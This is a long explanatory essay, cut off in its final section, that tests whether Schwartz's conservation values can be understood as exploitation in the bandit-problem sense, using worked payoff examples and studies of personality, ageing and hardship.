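# Where the comparison between human conservation values and exploitation breaks down

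## What are conservation values, and what is exploitation?

Conservation values are security, conformity and tradition, three of the ten basic human values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory. People who rank them high care about order, self-restraint and keeping things as they are. Exploitation is a term from the study of learning and decision-making, especially machine learning. A learner exploits when it chooses the option it currently estimates will give the highest reward, and explores when it tries a seemingly worse option to learn more.

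Schwartz contrasts conservation with openness to change, and learning theorists contrast exploitation with exploration. Both contrasts seem to be between sticking with what one knows and trying something else. Whether this makes a traditionalist a kind of exploiter depends on what the terms mean in each theory.

Schwartz does not use "conservation" to mean protecting nature, which he places in a different part of his scheme. He also does not use it to mean political conservatism, though conservation values and political conservatism may well go together in practice.

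### Ten values in a circle

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life. Holding across situations is what separates values from norms and attitudes. Someone who values not upsetting people cares about it at work, at home and on the bus, whereas a decision to keep quiet in one meeting applies only to that meeting.

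Values are also tied to emotion, and people use them as standards for judging actions, policies and one another. Most importantly for this comparison, people rank their values. Nearly everyone wants some safety and some novelty, but people differ in which they give up when they can't have both. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of churchgoing, which may serve a person's tradition, conformity, security and benevolence values at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

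Schwartz derives his values from three requirements of human life: individuals' biological needs, people's need to coordinate with each other, and the survival and welfare of groups. For example, he derives conformity from the observation that people can't interact smoothly, and groups can't hold together, unless individuals restrain impulses that might hurt others. The full list of values is below.

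| Value | What the person wants | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently; to choose, create and explore | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Shared between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
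| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | To hold back whatever might upset others or break social norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | To respect and accept the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

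Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motivations, and two values conflict more the further apart they are. Two axes summarise the circle. One runs between self-enhancement (pursuing one's own interests) and self-transcendence (concern for other people's). The other runs between openness to change and conservation, and can be compared with exploration and exploitation.

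Schwartz placed two values close together if a person could express both in a single act, and far apart if not. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of defying authority, which serves both self-direction and stimulation but puts self-direction in conflict with conformity. Schwartz later added other grounds for this arrangement, including whether people pursue a value to keep anxiety down.

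The circle also implies that if an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the other values should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Schwartz illustrates this with the European Social Survey of 2002–3, which asked more than 35,000 people how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave more importance to hedonism and universalism tended to agree, while those who gave more importance to conformity and tradition tended to disagree. He reports evidence for the general structure in samples from 67 nations.

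### The three conservation values

Security, the broadest of the three, covers the safety, harmony and stability of society, relationships and the self. In 2012, Schwartz and his colleagues split it into personal security (safety in one's immediate surroundings) and societal security (safety and stability in the wider society). Data from Italy, Spain and Germany support this distinction, since societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences and personal security did not predict it.

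Schwartz puts conformity and tradition in the same wedge of the circle because in both, people subordinate themselves to expectations that others impose. In conformity, the expectations come from people one deals with often, such as parents, teachers and bosses, and are current and may change, while in tradition they come from religious and cultural customs, which Schwartz describes as immutable expectations from the past. An employee who wears a tie because her manager likes ties can stop when a new manager arrives, but a man who fasts because his religion has always prescribed it can't expect the requirement to change.

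Schwartz explained in 2022 that tradition sits further out than conformity on the circle because it conflicts more strongly with the values on the opposite side. Conformity conflicts with them less, since a conformist whose friends take up something new has a reason to take it up too.

The 2012 revision divides these values further, splitting conformity into following rules and not upsetting people. Humility, which earlier questionnaires had mixed in with tradition, becomes a separate value on the border with self-transcendence. The revision distinguishes 19 values in all, and data from 6,059 people in ten countries largely supported their predicted order. The ten older values remain usable because the 19 divide the same circle more finely. But since "conservation" covers several distinct values, a claim that holds for one may fail for another.

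### The bandit problem

Exploration and exploitation get their exact meaning from a puzzle about gambling. A gambler faces a row of slot machines, known in old slang as "one-armed bandits". The machines pay out at different average rates, which she doesn't know. She can learn a machine's rate only by playing it, and each play on a poor machine is one she could have used on a good one.

Why exploring can be worthwhile is easiest to see with only two machines. Suppose one pays 0.60 every time. The gambler has never played the other, but she knows that it either always pays 0.90 or always pays 0.10, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Its expected payout is 0.50, so with only one play left, she should take the sure 0.60.

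With two plays left, trying the unknown machine first becomes the better choice. Half the time she gets 0.90 on both plays, for a total of 1.80. The other half she gets 0.10, goes back to the old machine for 0.60, and ends with 0.70. The average is 1.25, against 1.20 for staying with the old machine. With ten plays left, it is 7.25 against 6.00. The number of choices still to come is called the horizon, and in this example the gambler should try the unknown machine only because the horizon is longer, whether or not she likes new machines.

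Real machines pay irregularly, so an average over a few plays may be far off. A learner can allow for this by attaching a margin of uncertainty to each average. A simple choice is 1 divided by the square root of the number of trials, so four times as many trials halve the margin. For example, a learner might have the following record for four options with rewards between 0 and 1.

| Option | Average reward | Trials | Margin | Average plus margin | Average minus margin |
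|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.70 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.65 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.30 | 900 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

A learner who exploits ranks the options by average alone and picks B. An optimist ranks them by the average plus the margin and picks C. C's score of 1.15 reflects that it might be very good and has rarely been tried; it isn't a forecast, since no reward can exceed 1. A pessimist ranks them by the average minus the margin and picks A, which doesn't have the best average but is the least likely to disappoint. An imitator ignores rewards and picks D, the most frequent choice in the record, which has about two thirds of all the trials and the worst average in the table.

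Whoever made the record may have tried D 900 times because they were under orders, or because D was once the best option available. The reason makes no difference to what the imitator does.

So "keeping to the familiar" can mean at least three different rules: keeping to what has worked best (B), to what one can be surest of (A), or to what people do (D). In ordinary life the three often lead to the same choice, because people tend to repeat what works and so come to know it well, but the table is designed so that they lead to different ones.

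Exploitation is the hardest of the three to describe as a taste for the familiar. If B is removed, the exploiter chooses C, which has been tried four times, over A, which has been tried 400 times, because the number of trials doesn't affect its ranking. Pessimism does favour well-tried options, provided their results are tolerable, and imitation favours them unconditionally. If conservation values are an attachment to the tried and tested as such, exploitation seems the wrong one of the three to compare them with.

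Optimism is less of a standing preference than it looks. The optimist plays C to learn about it, and if C's average stays at 0.65, C's margin over B shrinks with every play. After 13 more plays, C's score has dropped below B's 0.90 and the optimist stops choosing C.

Researchers who study AI agents often use the two words more loosely. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compares agents built on large language models with people who entered Kaggle competitions, public contests in predictive modelling. The agents moved from trying new approaches to refining old ones faster and more steeply than the people did. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how agents learn in unfamiliar environments, similarly reports that people tried more varied strategies from one episode to the next, while agents more often reused what had worked before. Reusing what has worked could mean choosing B or choosing A.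 That ambiguity is harmless for many purposes, but a comparison with human values has to distinguish between the two.

### The case for the comparison

Still, the definitions give the comparison considerable support. Schwartz's openness values emphasise independent thought and action and readiness for new experience, while his conservation values emphasise self-restriction, order and resistance to change. His definition of self-direction, one of the openness values, includes the word "exploring". Without stretching either theory, we can see that this contrast and the one between exploration and exploitation both separate what has been tried from what hasn't.

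The two conflicts also have a similar structure. Schwartz writes that people can and do pursue competing values, "but not in a single act"; they do it through different acts, at different times and in different settings. A person might keep the family's Christmas and spend the summer hitchhiking. Similarly, the gambler can play only one machine at a time, so she has to alternate if she wants both to collect from B and to learn about C.

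This is probably the best single argument for the comparison, though the parallel is looser than it first appears. In the bandit problem, whether exploitation and exploration conflict depends on the numbers. If C's average had been 0.75, playing C once would have served both, because the best-looking option would also have been the least known. In Schwartz's circle, the conflict is between motivations, and it remains even when a new way of doing things promises better results, because adopting it still means breaking with the old way.

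Both balances also shift with circumstances, sometimes in the same direction. A gambler with few plays left should explore less, because there are few chances left to use what he learns. Schwartz expects stimulation values to matter less as people grow older, and security, conformity and tradition values to matter more. But his reasons are that novelty and risk are more threatening as strength and memory decline, and that people in middle life have work and families to preserve. These reasons concern the harm a failed experiment could do, not the number of chances left, so the shared direction is weaker evidence for the comparison than it looks.

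Psychologists have drawn links of this kind before, mostly for personality traits. In *Openness to Experience*, Dubourg, Jach and colleagues (2026) argue that openness, one of the "Big Five" broad dimensions psychologists use to describe differences in personality, combines curiosity with a tolerance for ambiguity. They propose that people and other animals explore more or less depending on their surroundings. Where food is plentiful and predators are few, they lose little by exploring and may benefit later, but in harsh conditions they do better to take what they can get.

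Their evidence from animals fits the proposal well. When researchers gave wild meerkats extra food, the young ones played more. Honeybees with larger energy reserves foraged more widely, and killifish from lakes without predators began exploring sooner than killifish from lakes with many. The human evidence is less direct because it is largely correlational. People who grew up in more prosperous or secure homes score higher on Openness, as do people in richer countries, though Dubourg and colleagues note findings that do not fit.

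They write that when resources are scarce or the risk of predation is high, animals' tendencies contract towards "exploitation and caution". The four-option table shows that these can be different. A hungry animal that goes to the richest known patch of food is choosing B, while a frightened one that goes to the patch it is surest of is choosing A. A well-fed killifish in a lake full of predators has a reason to be cautious but no particular reason to exploit.

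Linking the Openness trait to Schwartz's axis also takes a further step. Studies have found a strong correlation between Openness and self-direction values. But when Schwartz and colleagues reanalysed one data set and separated independence of thought from independence of action, independence of thought accounted for the whole association. Dubourg and colleagues' explanation may therefore apply to only one part of one value at the open end, and it would not follow that the conservation end is exploitation.

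*Cybernetic Big Five Theory* (DeYoung, 2014) proposes the more ambitious link. It treats a personality as a cybernetic system, one that pursues goals and corrects itself by feedback, and groups the Big Five traits under two broader ones. Plasticity, which combines Extraversion and Openness, is exploration, meaning the creation of new goals, strategies and ways of understanding the world. Stability, which combines Conscientiousness, Agreeableness and freedom from negative emotion, protects existing goals and strategies from disruption. DeYoung argues that people need both because the unknown is threatening as well as promising.

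That sounds much like Schwartz's axis, and DeYoung, citing Schwartz, allows that values may count as traits where they concern things found in every culture. But DeYoung treats his two broad traits, Plasticity and Stability, as separate dimensions. He says the opposite of Plasticity is rigidity and the opposite of Stability is instability. When measured well, the two traits are nearly uncorrelated, so a person can be high or low in both. The University of Minnesota's *Stability and Plasticity* describes a later study that used self-reports, peer reports and data from several cultures, and found strong evidence that the two traits are more than statistical artefacts.

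DeYoung's theory is the closest to the comparison between conservation values and exploitation, but it also raises a problem for it. If conservation corresponds to Stability and openness to Plasticity, then Schwartz's single axis should split into two. If conservation corresponds to rigidity instead, the axis can remain single, but conservation is then only a lack of exploration, which leaves out the goals of order and restraint that Schwartz describes.

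*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) comes close to the comparison in practice. The study gave AI coding agents written statements of Schwartz's values. Under its version of openness, an agent should prefer a bold transformation to a safe, incremental tweak, which is nearly an instruction to explore. But this adapts Schwartz's value to a programming task, which doesn't establish that the adaptation is faithful. A short search found no argument for the comparison across Schwartz's whole axis, including conformity and tradition, though one may exist.

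### What a good match would require

Almost any preference for old things over new ones loosely resembles exploitation. For the comparison to explain anything, conservation values and exploitation should have the same triggers, respond the same way when payoffs change, and be about the same things.

The first difference concerns the supposed trigger, uncertainty about the reward. Exploration makes sense when a learner doesn't know how good an option is and has time to use what it finds out. If it already knows, it can simply rank the new option against the others. Someone who values tradition highly might be invited to replace his family's usual funeral rites with a different ceremony. If he has attended several such ceremonies, knows precisely what they are like, and still refuses, uncertainty about the reward isn't what held him back. The findings on Openness raise a similar doubt. Dubourg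 and colleagues report strong evidence that chronic hardship lowers Openness but very little evidence that unpredictability does, which fits poorly with the idea that uncertainty is the trigger.

Changing the rewards gives a sharper test, because the rules in the table respond so differently. Suppose that every further trial of the chosen option yields nothing. The exploiter leaves B after two failures, when B's average falls just below C's 0.65. The pessimist leaves A only after 39 failures in a row. Failures never make the imitator leave D. If holding a tradition were exploitation, people would drop a custom about as soon as something else seemed to work better. If they keep it for a long time and then drop it, pessimism is the better model. If results make no difference, imitation is the better model.

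According to Schwartz, people usually give more importance to values they can easily attain and less to those whose pursuit is blocked. Security and power follow the opposite pattern. People who live through economic hardship and social upheaval give them more importance than people who live in comfort and safety do. No rule in the table makes a reward more valuable because it has become scarce. This difference doesn't refute the comparison, because the importance of a goal is not the same as the estimated reward of an option. But anyone who defends the comparison has to say which of the two a conservation value corresponds to, and Schwartz's definition of values as goals suggests it is the importance of a goal.

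The last point of comparison is what each person cares about. The gambler cares only about her total winnings. Someone high in conformity cares about not upsetting other people or breaking their rules, someone high in tradition about customs, and someone high in societal security about the stability of a whole country. A defender of the comparison can reply that a reward may be anything, so a learner could count a parent's approval or a stable government as its reward.

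The reply is correct, but it weakens the comparison. If any goal can go into the reward, then exploitation fits every value on the circle equally well and has no special tie to conservation. A skydiver who goes back every Sunday to the club that has given her the best jumps is exploiting, even though she may rank stimulation above everything else. Conservation would match exploitation only if the conservation-minded person kept to the old way because of what it yields and was willing to trade it for anything that yielded more.

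## Do people with stronger conservation values explore less?

If conservation values are a kind of exploitation, people who rank them high should explore less than others, even where no custom or rule is at stake. For example, a traditionalist choosing among slot machines should settle on one sooner. People with fewer choices ahead of them should also explore less and hold stronger conservation values, which suggests that these values should strengthen with age. And if plenty and safety encourage exploration, as Dubourg and colleagues argue, conservation values should weaken among people who have both.

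Researchers could test the prediction about individuals by giving the same people Schwartz's questionnaire and a bandit task. A search of the open-access papers in PubMed found no study that did this. The closest results relate political ideology to behavior in a learning game called BeanFest, and personality traits to behavior in bandit tasks.

### Curiosity and slot machines

The most thorough study of personality and bandit tasks is *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025). In it, 236 people completed three bandit tasks, three tests of working memory and five questionnaires, and 175 of them completed everything again six weeks later. The questionnaires covered curiosity and the Big Five trait of openness but not Schwartz's values, so the study provides only indirect evidence about his axis, through the overlap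 between the openness trait and self-direction.

In the first task, called the Horizon task, players choose between two machines. The computer dictates their first four choices, and they then get either one free choice or six. The second task also has two machines, but their average payouts sometimes drift during a round of ten choices. In the third, the "restless bandit", the payouts of four machines drift throughout 200 choices, so the best machine at the start may be a poor one by the end.

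Witte and colleagues estimated two tendencies from each player's choices. One is how strongly the player favours the machine with the higher estimated reward. They call this "value-guided exploration", which is confusing because a player who scores high on it usually picks the machine that looks best, which is exploitation. The other is how strongly the player favours the machine he knows less about. This corresponds to the margin that optimists add and pessimists subtract in the table of four options.

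Neither tendency was very stable over six weeks. On a scale where 1 means that players kept exactly the same relative positions, the two tendencies scored only 0.11 and 0.30 in the Horizon task, and between 0.47 and 0.51 in the other two tasks. Most of the questionnaires scored above 0.75. Scores also correlated weakly across tasks. The preference for little-known machines correlated at 0.39 between the two tasks with drifting payouts, but at only 0.12 and 0.17 between those tasks and the Horizon task. For the preference for high-reward machines, one of the correlations was negative.

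Witte and colleagues then simplified their models and combined the results of the three tasks into one score for each tendency. The combined score for favouring high rewards was much more stable, at 0.78. But neither combined score correlated significantly with curiosity or openness, and all four correlations were between −0.13 and 0.15.

Working memory, the ability to hold and update information in mind, did predict how people played. It correlated at 0.37 with favouring high rewards and at 0.16 with favouring little-known machines. This counts against treating exploitation in these tasks as a small-scale version of traditionalism. Exploiting well requires remembering which machine has paid best, and nothing in Schwartz's account implies that people who keep customs have better memories.

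The combined scores also correlated positively with each other, at 0.64, so players who paid more attention to rewards tended to be more willing to try what they didn't know, whereas openness and conservation are opposites on Schwartz's axis. However, Witte and colleagues cite an earlier study of nine tasks, by Jach and colleagues, in which the two tendencies were opposite ends of a single factor. Memory may explain part of the positive correlation, because a player who loses track of the machines can't respond sensibly to either their rewards or their uncertainty.

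The average player in the restless bandit avoided the machines they knew least about, even though seeking them out would have earned them more. This is closer to the pessimist's choice in the table (A) than the exploiter's (B). If ordinary caution in a bandit task looks more like pessimism than exploitation, exploitation is a doubtful model for the caution of people high in conservation.

### Is there a general tendency to explore?

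Schwartz defines values as holding across situations. Conservation can therefore be a reluctance to explore only if people's reluctance to explore is consistent across tasks.

Von Helversen, Mata and colleagues (2018), in *Foraging, exploration, or search?*, tested whether 261 people had a general tendency to explore. Participants fished in a series of ponds, chose a candidate from a line of applicants, and played a bandit task with five options. Exploring meant visiting more ponds, considering more applicants before accepting one, or switching more often between options. Everyone did two versions of each task and explored to a similar degree in both, with correlations of 0.82 for fishing, 0.95 for the bandit and 0.62 for the applicants, according to Koutstaal (2025), in *Self-guided transitions and creative idea search*. But no single factor explained exploration in all three tasks. People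 who switched more between the bandit's options even tended to explore slightly less in the other two tasks.

A larger study by Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, reached much the same conclusion. It compared seven behavioural measures from five tasks with four self-report measures in 678 people. The journal accepted the researchers' plan before they reported any results, which made it harder to select convenient ones. Most of the behavioural measures agreed too little, with each other or with the self-reports, to count as measures of the same thing. Yet when 254 participants repeated the study a month later, they tended to approach each task as they had before, so their habits were stable but specific to particular tasks.

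Koutstaal suggests that differences between the measures may hide a general tendency. Some measures of exploration count ponds and others count switches, and some tasks limit the player's time while others limit the number of choices. She gave people two problems at once, let them move freely between them, and counted the moves in the same way for every kind of problem. Individuals were clearly consistent when measured this way. This is the best evidence here for a general tendency, though moving between two puzzles when you can always go back may have little to do with giving up a way of life.

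### Are bandit tasks too poor a test?

A defender of the comparison can reply that measures this noisy can't refute anything, and this is partly right. Noise in either measure shrinks the observed correlation to the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose that conservation and reluctance to explore really correlate at 0.30. With a questionnaire reliability of 0.75 and a task reliability of 0.50, the correlation would appear as about 0.18, and a study of 175 people would detect it roughly two times in three. With the least reliable measure in the Horizon task, it would appear as about 0.08, and the same study would miss it four times in five.

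The tasks may also give people too little reason to explore. When Witte and colleagues checked the rewards in their Horizon task, they found that trying the less familiar machine never changed which machine looked better, because players had already learned enough from the four dictated choices. They also note that in bandit tasks generally, the best possible strategy usually earns only a few cents more than a rule of thumb. With so little at stake, someone who would never change his religion might or might not bother to switch slot machines.

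These points are a good reason not to treat the missing correlation with openness as a refutation, but they don't support the comparison either. The noise didn't hide every correlation, since one with working memory still appeared. Combining tasks also removes some of the noise, and the correlations with openness stayed near zero after Witte and colleagues did this. A better defense would be that exploration varies from one area of life to another, so that a person might be adventurous with food and cautious about family. Witte and colleagues consider this possibility, but accepting it means giving up the claim that conservation is a general tendency to exploit.

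A better test would use Schwartz's questionnaire and several tasks in which payouts drift, so that exploring stays worthwhile. It would also distinguish exploitation from pessimism. If conservation is exploitation, people high in it should put more weight on estimated reward and ignore uncertainty, whereas if it is pessimism, they should avoid options they know little about. Researchers could also measure conformity, tradition and security separately, since the three might give different results. *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration* describes a useful design, a two-armed bandit task that pays out shades of colour instead of points. In one version, players learn which colour they need only after they finish sampling, so they can explore without giving up any reward.

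### Growing older

To check whether conservation values rise as people age, researchers must follow the same people for years. Otherwise they can't tell the effects of ageing from those of being born in a different era.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) reports that conservation values rose in two German samples. One followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from 1999, when their average age was 28, to 2017, when it was 46. Their average conservation rating rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8. The other sample included 7,833 people from a national survey, with data from 1990 to 2016. Their conservation rating rose by about 0.4 of a point on a four-point scale. A third German sample, of 1,027 people, served only to check that different questionnaires measured similar values.

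The national result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. That survey didn't use Schwartz's questions, so Smallenbroek and colleagues measured conservation by how much people valued a happy partnership and having children. People may well care more about children at 45 than at 21 without becoming less willing to try new things.

Openness to change fits the horizon explanation less well. Among the activists, it fell from 4.76 to 4.58 over ten years and returned to 4.76 by their mid-forties. A person's remaining years only decrease, so a shrinking horizon can't explain the recovery. Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest that careers and young families may leave people in their thirties with little capacity for openness. In the national sample, openness fell and then levelled off.

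The timing is also a problem. The horizon should matter most near the end, but in the national sample, values changed most between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties and settled by the late forties. In the earlier two-machine example, trying the unknown machine was worthwhile with as few as two plays left, and a man of 40 deciding how to spend his Saturdays has well over a thousand left. The horizon may shorten early for rare decisions, such as choosing a career or a country to live in, but such decisions cover only a small part of what people mean by tradition or conformity.

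Experience is a better explanation for the comparison. A learner's uncertainty falls fastest over the first few trials, so the learner should explore a lot at first, then much less, and then settle. That pattern resembles the German one. If experience is the reason, older people keep to what they know because they have already compared it with other things. This would explain why someone stops trying new restaurants, but it is harder to see why it would make him care more about politeness, one of the items that measured conservation among the activists.

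Self-transcendence, or concern for others, also rose in both long-running German samples, from 6.19 to 6.41 among the activists. A horizon explanation predicts movement along the axis from openness to conservation, but self-transcendence lies on the other axis. A gambler with few plays left has reason to choose a machine she knows, but that gives her no reason to start caring about other gamblers' winnings. Smallenbroek and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for both increases. As people age, they become more involved in social networks and more dependent on them, so the two groups of values that concern relations with others, conservation and self-transcendence, both grow.

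A defender of the comparison could cite socioemotional selectivity theory, which Smallenbroek and colleagues mention, because it does involve a horizon. It holds that people who feel their time is limited turn from personal goals, such as a career, to close relationships. But this means that a shorter horizon changes what people want, whereas in a bandit problem it changes only how the gambler should pursue the same goal. The theory also fits benevolence better than it fits universalism, which extends to strangers and nature.

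Studies in other countries make the basic trend less certain. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, review a New Zealand study by Milfont and colleagues in which older people rated conservation higher than younger people did, but individuals' ratings of it fell over three years. In a 12-year Dutch study by Leijen and colleagues, people in all but the oldest generation came to value security more, while conformity didn't change. Self-direction rose and stimulation mostly fell. If people simply explored less as they aged, both of these openness values should have fallen.

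Broad categories can also hide opposite trends. Gvirtz and colleagues, in *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025), compared 80,814 people aged 18 to 75. As Setionago (2026) reports in *How your personal values change as you age*, older people placed more importance than younger people on one part of conformity, respect, and less on another, behaving properly. The four broad groups of values explained about 4% of the variation in age, while the 20 individual questions explained about 12%. The study compared different people at a single time, so some of these age differences may be generational. Young Americans were also heavily overrepresented. Still, a theory that predicts one trend for conservation as a whole doesn't explain why two parts of conformity trend in opposite directions.

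Liquin and Gopnik cite evidence that older adults explore less in experiments. The horizon explanation doesn't account for this, because a woman of 75 and a woman of 25 who play the same 200-choice game have the same number of choices left in it. If the older woman explores less, the cause must be something else, such as memory, caution, or a habit from outside the laboratory.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik describes childhood as a protected time for exploring, when adults provide for children who are still learning how the world works. Dubourg and colleagues take a similar view. Parents supply food and protection, so a child's failed experiments do less harm, and what the child learns can be useful for decades. Safety and a long horizon both favour exploring, so their effects are hard to separate in childhood. Liquin and Gopnik add a clue in favour of safety. Adults tend to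 dislike gambles with unknown odds, while children as young as five show no such dislike, so adults seem to have acquired pessimism, meaning a penalty on uncertainty.

### Plenty and hardship

Dubourg and colleagues base part of their case about people on changes over time. For example, average openness rose in cities after housing costs did. They treat costly housing as a sign that a city offers more amenities, and attribute the increase in openness partly to more open people moving in and partly to residents adapting to those around them. But new arrivals can raise a city's average without anyone's personality changing, and higher rents don't make tenants richer.

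Bandit theory doesn't obviously predict that wealth affects exploration. The gambler with two plays left expects 1.25 if she tries the unknown machine first and 1.20 if she stays with the old one. An extra 100 beforehand would raise those totals to 101.25 and 101.20, so her best choice would still be to try the unknown machine first.

Wealth starts to matter if she has a minimum to meet, and hardship discourages exploring only while the familiar option meets that minimum. Suppose she needs 1.00 by the end or she goes hungry. The old machine gives her 1.20 for certain, while the unknown one gives her either 1.80 or 0.70, so she goes hungry half the time if she tries it. With savings of 0.30, she can try it and still have enough even if it gives her 0.70, as Dubourg and colleagues would expect. But if she needs 1.50 and has no savings, only the unknown machine can give her enough.

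Danger has a more direct effect, because it can shorten the horizon. If the gambler might die before her second play, trying the unknown machine loses her 0.10 on average now and gains her 0.15 later only if she survives. Trying it is therefore worthwhile only when her chance of surviving is above two thirds. So bandit theory predicts less exploration where death rates are high, and high death rates are part of what Dubourg and colleagues mean by a harsh environment.

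They also report that conditions early in life tend to predict openness better than present conditions do, and that feeling insecure often predicts it better than income or education. In bandit theory, a gambler's best choice depends on what she knows and how many plays she has left, so a poor childhood should affect it only through what it taught her to expect. Early hardship can therefore have lasting effects without her preferring old things to new ones.

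Bandit theory and human values differ most clearly when conditions are unstable. When payouts drift, old information goes out of date, so the learner should keep exploring. Witte and colleagues confirmed this for their own tasks: favouring little-known machines greatly increased earnings in the restless bandit but made no difference in the Horizon task, where payouts stayed the same. Schwartz, by contrast, expects social upheaval to make people value security more, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite studies that found that values changed after terrorist attacks and during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who respond to upheaval by holding on to what they have do so when their knowledge of which options are best is least reliable, which makes much more sense as a way to avoid harm than as a way to maximise reward.

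## Does security seek reward or avoid threat?

An exploiter chooses whichever option has been most rewarding so far. Someone who values security wants to avoid certain events, such as a burglary, a serious illness or the collapse of a government. An option that brings little reward can satisfy her completely if it prevents those events.

Suppose a woman has savings equal to a year's rent. She can leave them in the bank, where they will keep their value, or lend them to a friend who is opening a restaurant. Two times in three, the restaurant succeeds and she gets back 2.25 times her money. Otherwise she loses all of it. The average return is 1.5 times what she put in, so an exploiter who cared only about money would lend it. A woman who ranks security high may well leave it in the bank, even though she knows the exact odds and knows that lending pays more on average, because she cares more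 about having the rent.

A person can also have enough security, whereas for an exploiter a higher reward is always better. Once a front door has a good lock, a second lock adds a little safety and a tenth adds almost none.

### Is a threat just a negative reward?

The obvious answer to this objection is to count harm as negative reward, as engineers routinely do when they train robots. A robot that loses ten points whenever it hits a wall learns to avoid walls without needing a separate notion of danger.

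Psychologists distinguish promotion, the pursuit of gains, from prevention, the avoidance of losses, but the distinction doesn't affect the best choice in a bandit problem with a fixed number of plays. Two machines that pay 5 and 2 pose the same problem as two that pay −1 and −4, because subtracting 6 from every payout leaves the difference between the machines unchanged. The learner should pick the first machine in both cases.

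The woman with the savings fits this account too. If losing the rent money counts as −2 for her rather than 0, lending is worth only 0.83 on average, less than the 1 she has by leaving the money alone. From the penalty, we can also predict that she will lend once a successful restaurant would return more than 2.5 times her money. That seems realistic for most people, who do accept danger if they get enough in return, as when they drive to work or take well-paid jobs on oil rigs. Someone who would refuse however large the return is keeping to a limit on risk, which machine-learning researchers usually handle separately from the reward.

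However, the penalty then explains most of her behavior, as any other goal written into the reward would. Her sister could have a penalty of zero, exploit just as much, and put all her money into restaurants.

### When a mistake ends the game

Ordinary bandit problems also leave out the danger of a fatal mistake, which takes away every choice a person would have had afterwards. A gambler who picks a bad machine loses one play and can then choose again.

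In a hypothetical game, a player must commit to one of two options for the whole game. The safe option pays 1 a round. The risky option pays 3 for each round she survives, but each round there is a 0.1 chance that the game ends and she gets nothing more. She knows all this before she chooses.

The safe option yields 1 per round, or *T* over *T* rounds. With the risky option, she has a 0.9 chance of surviving the first round, a 0.81 chance of surviving the first two, and so on, so her expected reward is 2.70 in the first round, 2.43 in the second and 2.19 in the third. Her expected total over *T* rounds is 27(1 − 0.9^*T*), which never exceeds 27.

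| Rounds | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 10 | 17.59 |
| 25 | 25 | 25.06 |
| 26 | 26 | 25.26 |
| 50 | 50 | 26.86 |
| 100 | 100 | 27.00 |

The risky option is better for games of up to 25 rounds, and the safe option is better for longer games. A longer future therefore favours caution here, whereas it favoured trying the unknown machine in the earlier example with two slot machines. That gambler could keep playing after a disappointing machine and use what she had learned, but in this game there is nothing to learn, and a failure forfeits all the remaining rounds. So a person with decades ahead of her has good reason both to try new restaurants and to stay away from cliff edges.

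This example supports the idea that avoiding a threat can be a way of seeking reward. The player wants the highest total. She has no fear or special dislike of risk, but the prospect of losing future rewards is enough to make her careful. Her caution is not exploitation in the everyday sense of going for the best immediate payoff, though, because she gives up an average of 1.70 in the first round.

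If the player can switch between options, her best strategy is to play safe until ten rounds are left and then choose the risky option every time. A 0.1 chance of ruin reduces the expected value of the later rounds by a tenth, so it is worth accepting for an extra 1.70 only if those rounds are worth less than 17. The last ten rounds are worth 17.59 if she plays them well, and the last nine are worth 16.54, so the risk first becomes worth taking with ten rounds left, when nine are still to come.

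That is the opposite of the trend in the German samples, where conservation values rose with age. Schwartz's point that risks become more threatening as strength declines could explain the difference. If frailty raises the chance of ruin from 0.1 to 0.3, the player should take risks only in the last three rounds. The reward account can explain growing caution in old age only if the danger grows fast enough to outweigh the effect of having less time left.

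The effect of hardship is harder to explain by reward maximisation. Suppose the cost of living takes 0.9 out of every round the player survives, so the safe option leaves her with 0.1 and the risky one with 2.1. If she has to commit to one option, the risky one is now better for games of up to 188 rounds instead of 25, because surviving to play more safe rounds is now worth very little. But Schwartz says people who live through economic hardship give security more importance. To match this, we would have to add that hardship makes ruin more likely, or that people consider ruin much worse than getting nothing. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither follows from maximising reward.

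A reward account can therefore reproduce much cautious behaviour, including caution that increases with danger and gives way when the payoff for taking a risk is large enough. It can even reproduce a point at which a person has enough safety and stops seeking more, if the reward is 1 for being safe and 0 otherwise. It has more difficulty with changes in what a person cares about, because in every version of the game the player wants the same thing and only her circumstances change. Schwartz's questionnaires measure how important people consider a goal, and that importance can rise or fall.

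### The hot stove effect

People sometimes avoid things that aren't dangerous. Mark Twain wrote that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. Because the cat stays away, it never finds out that most stove lids are cold.

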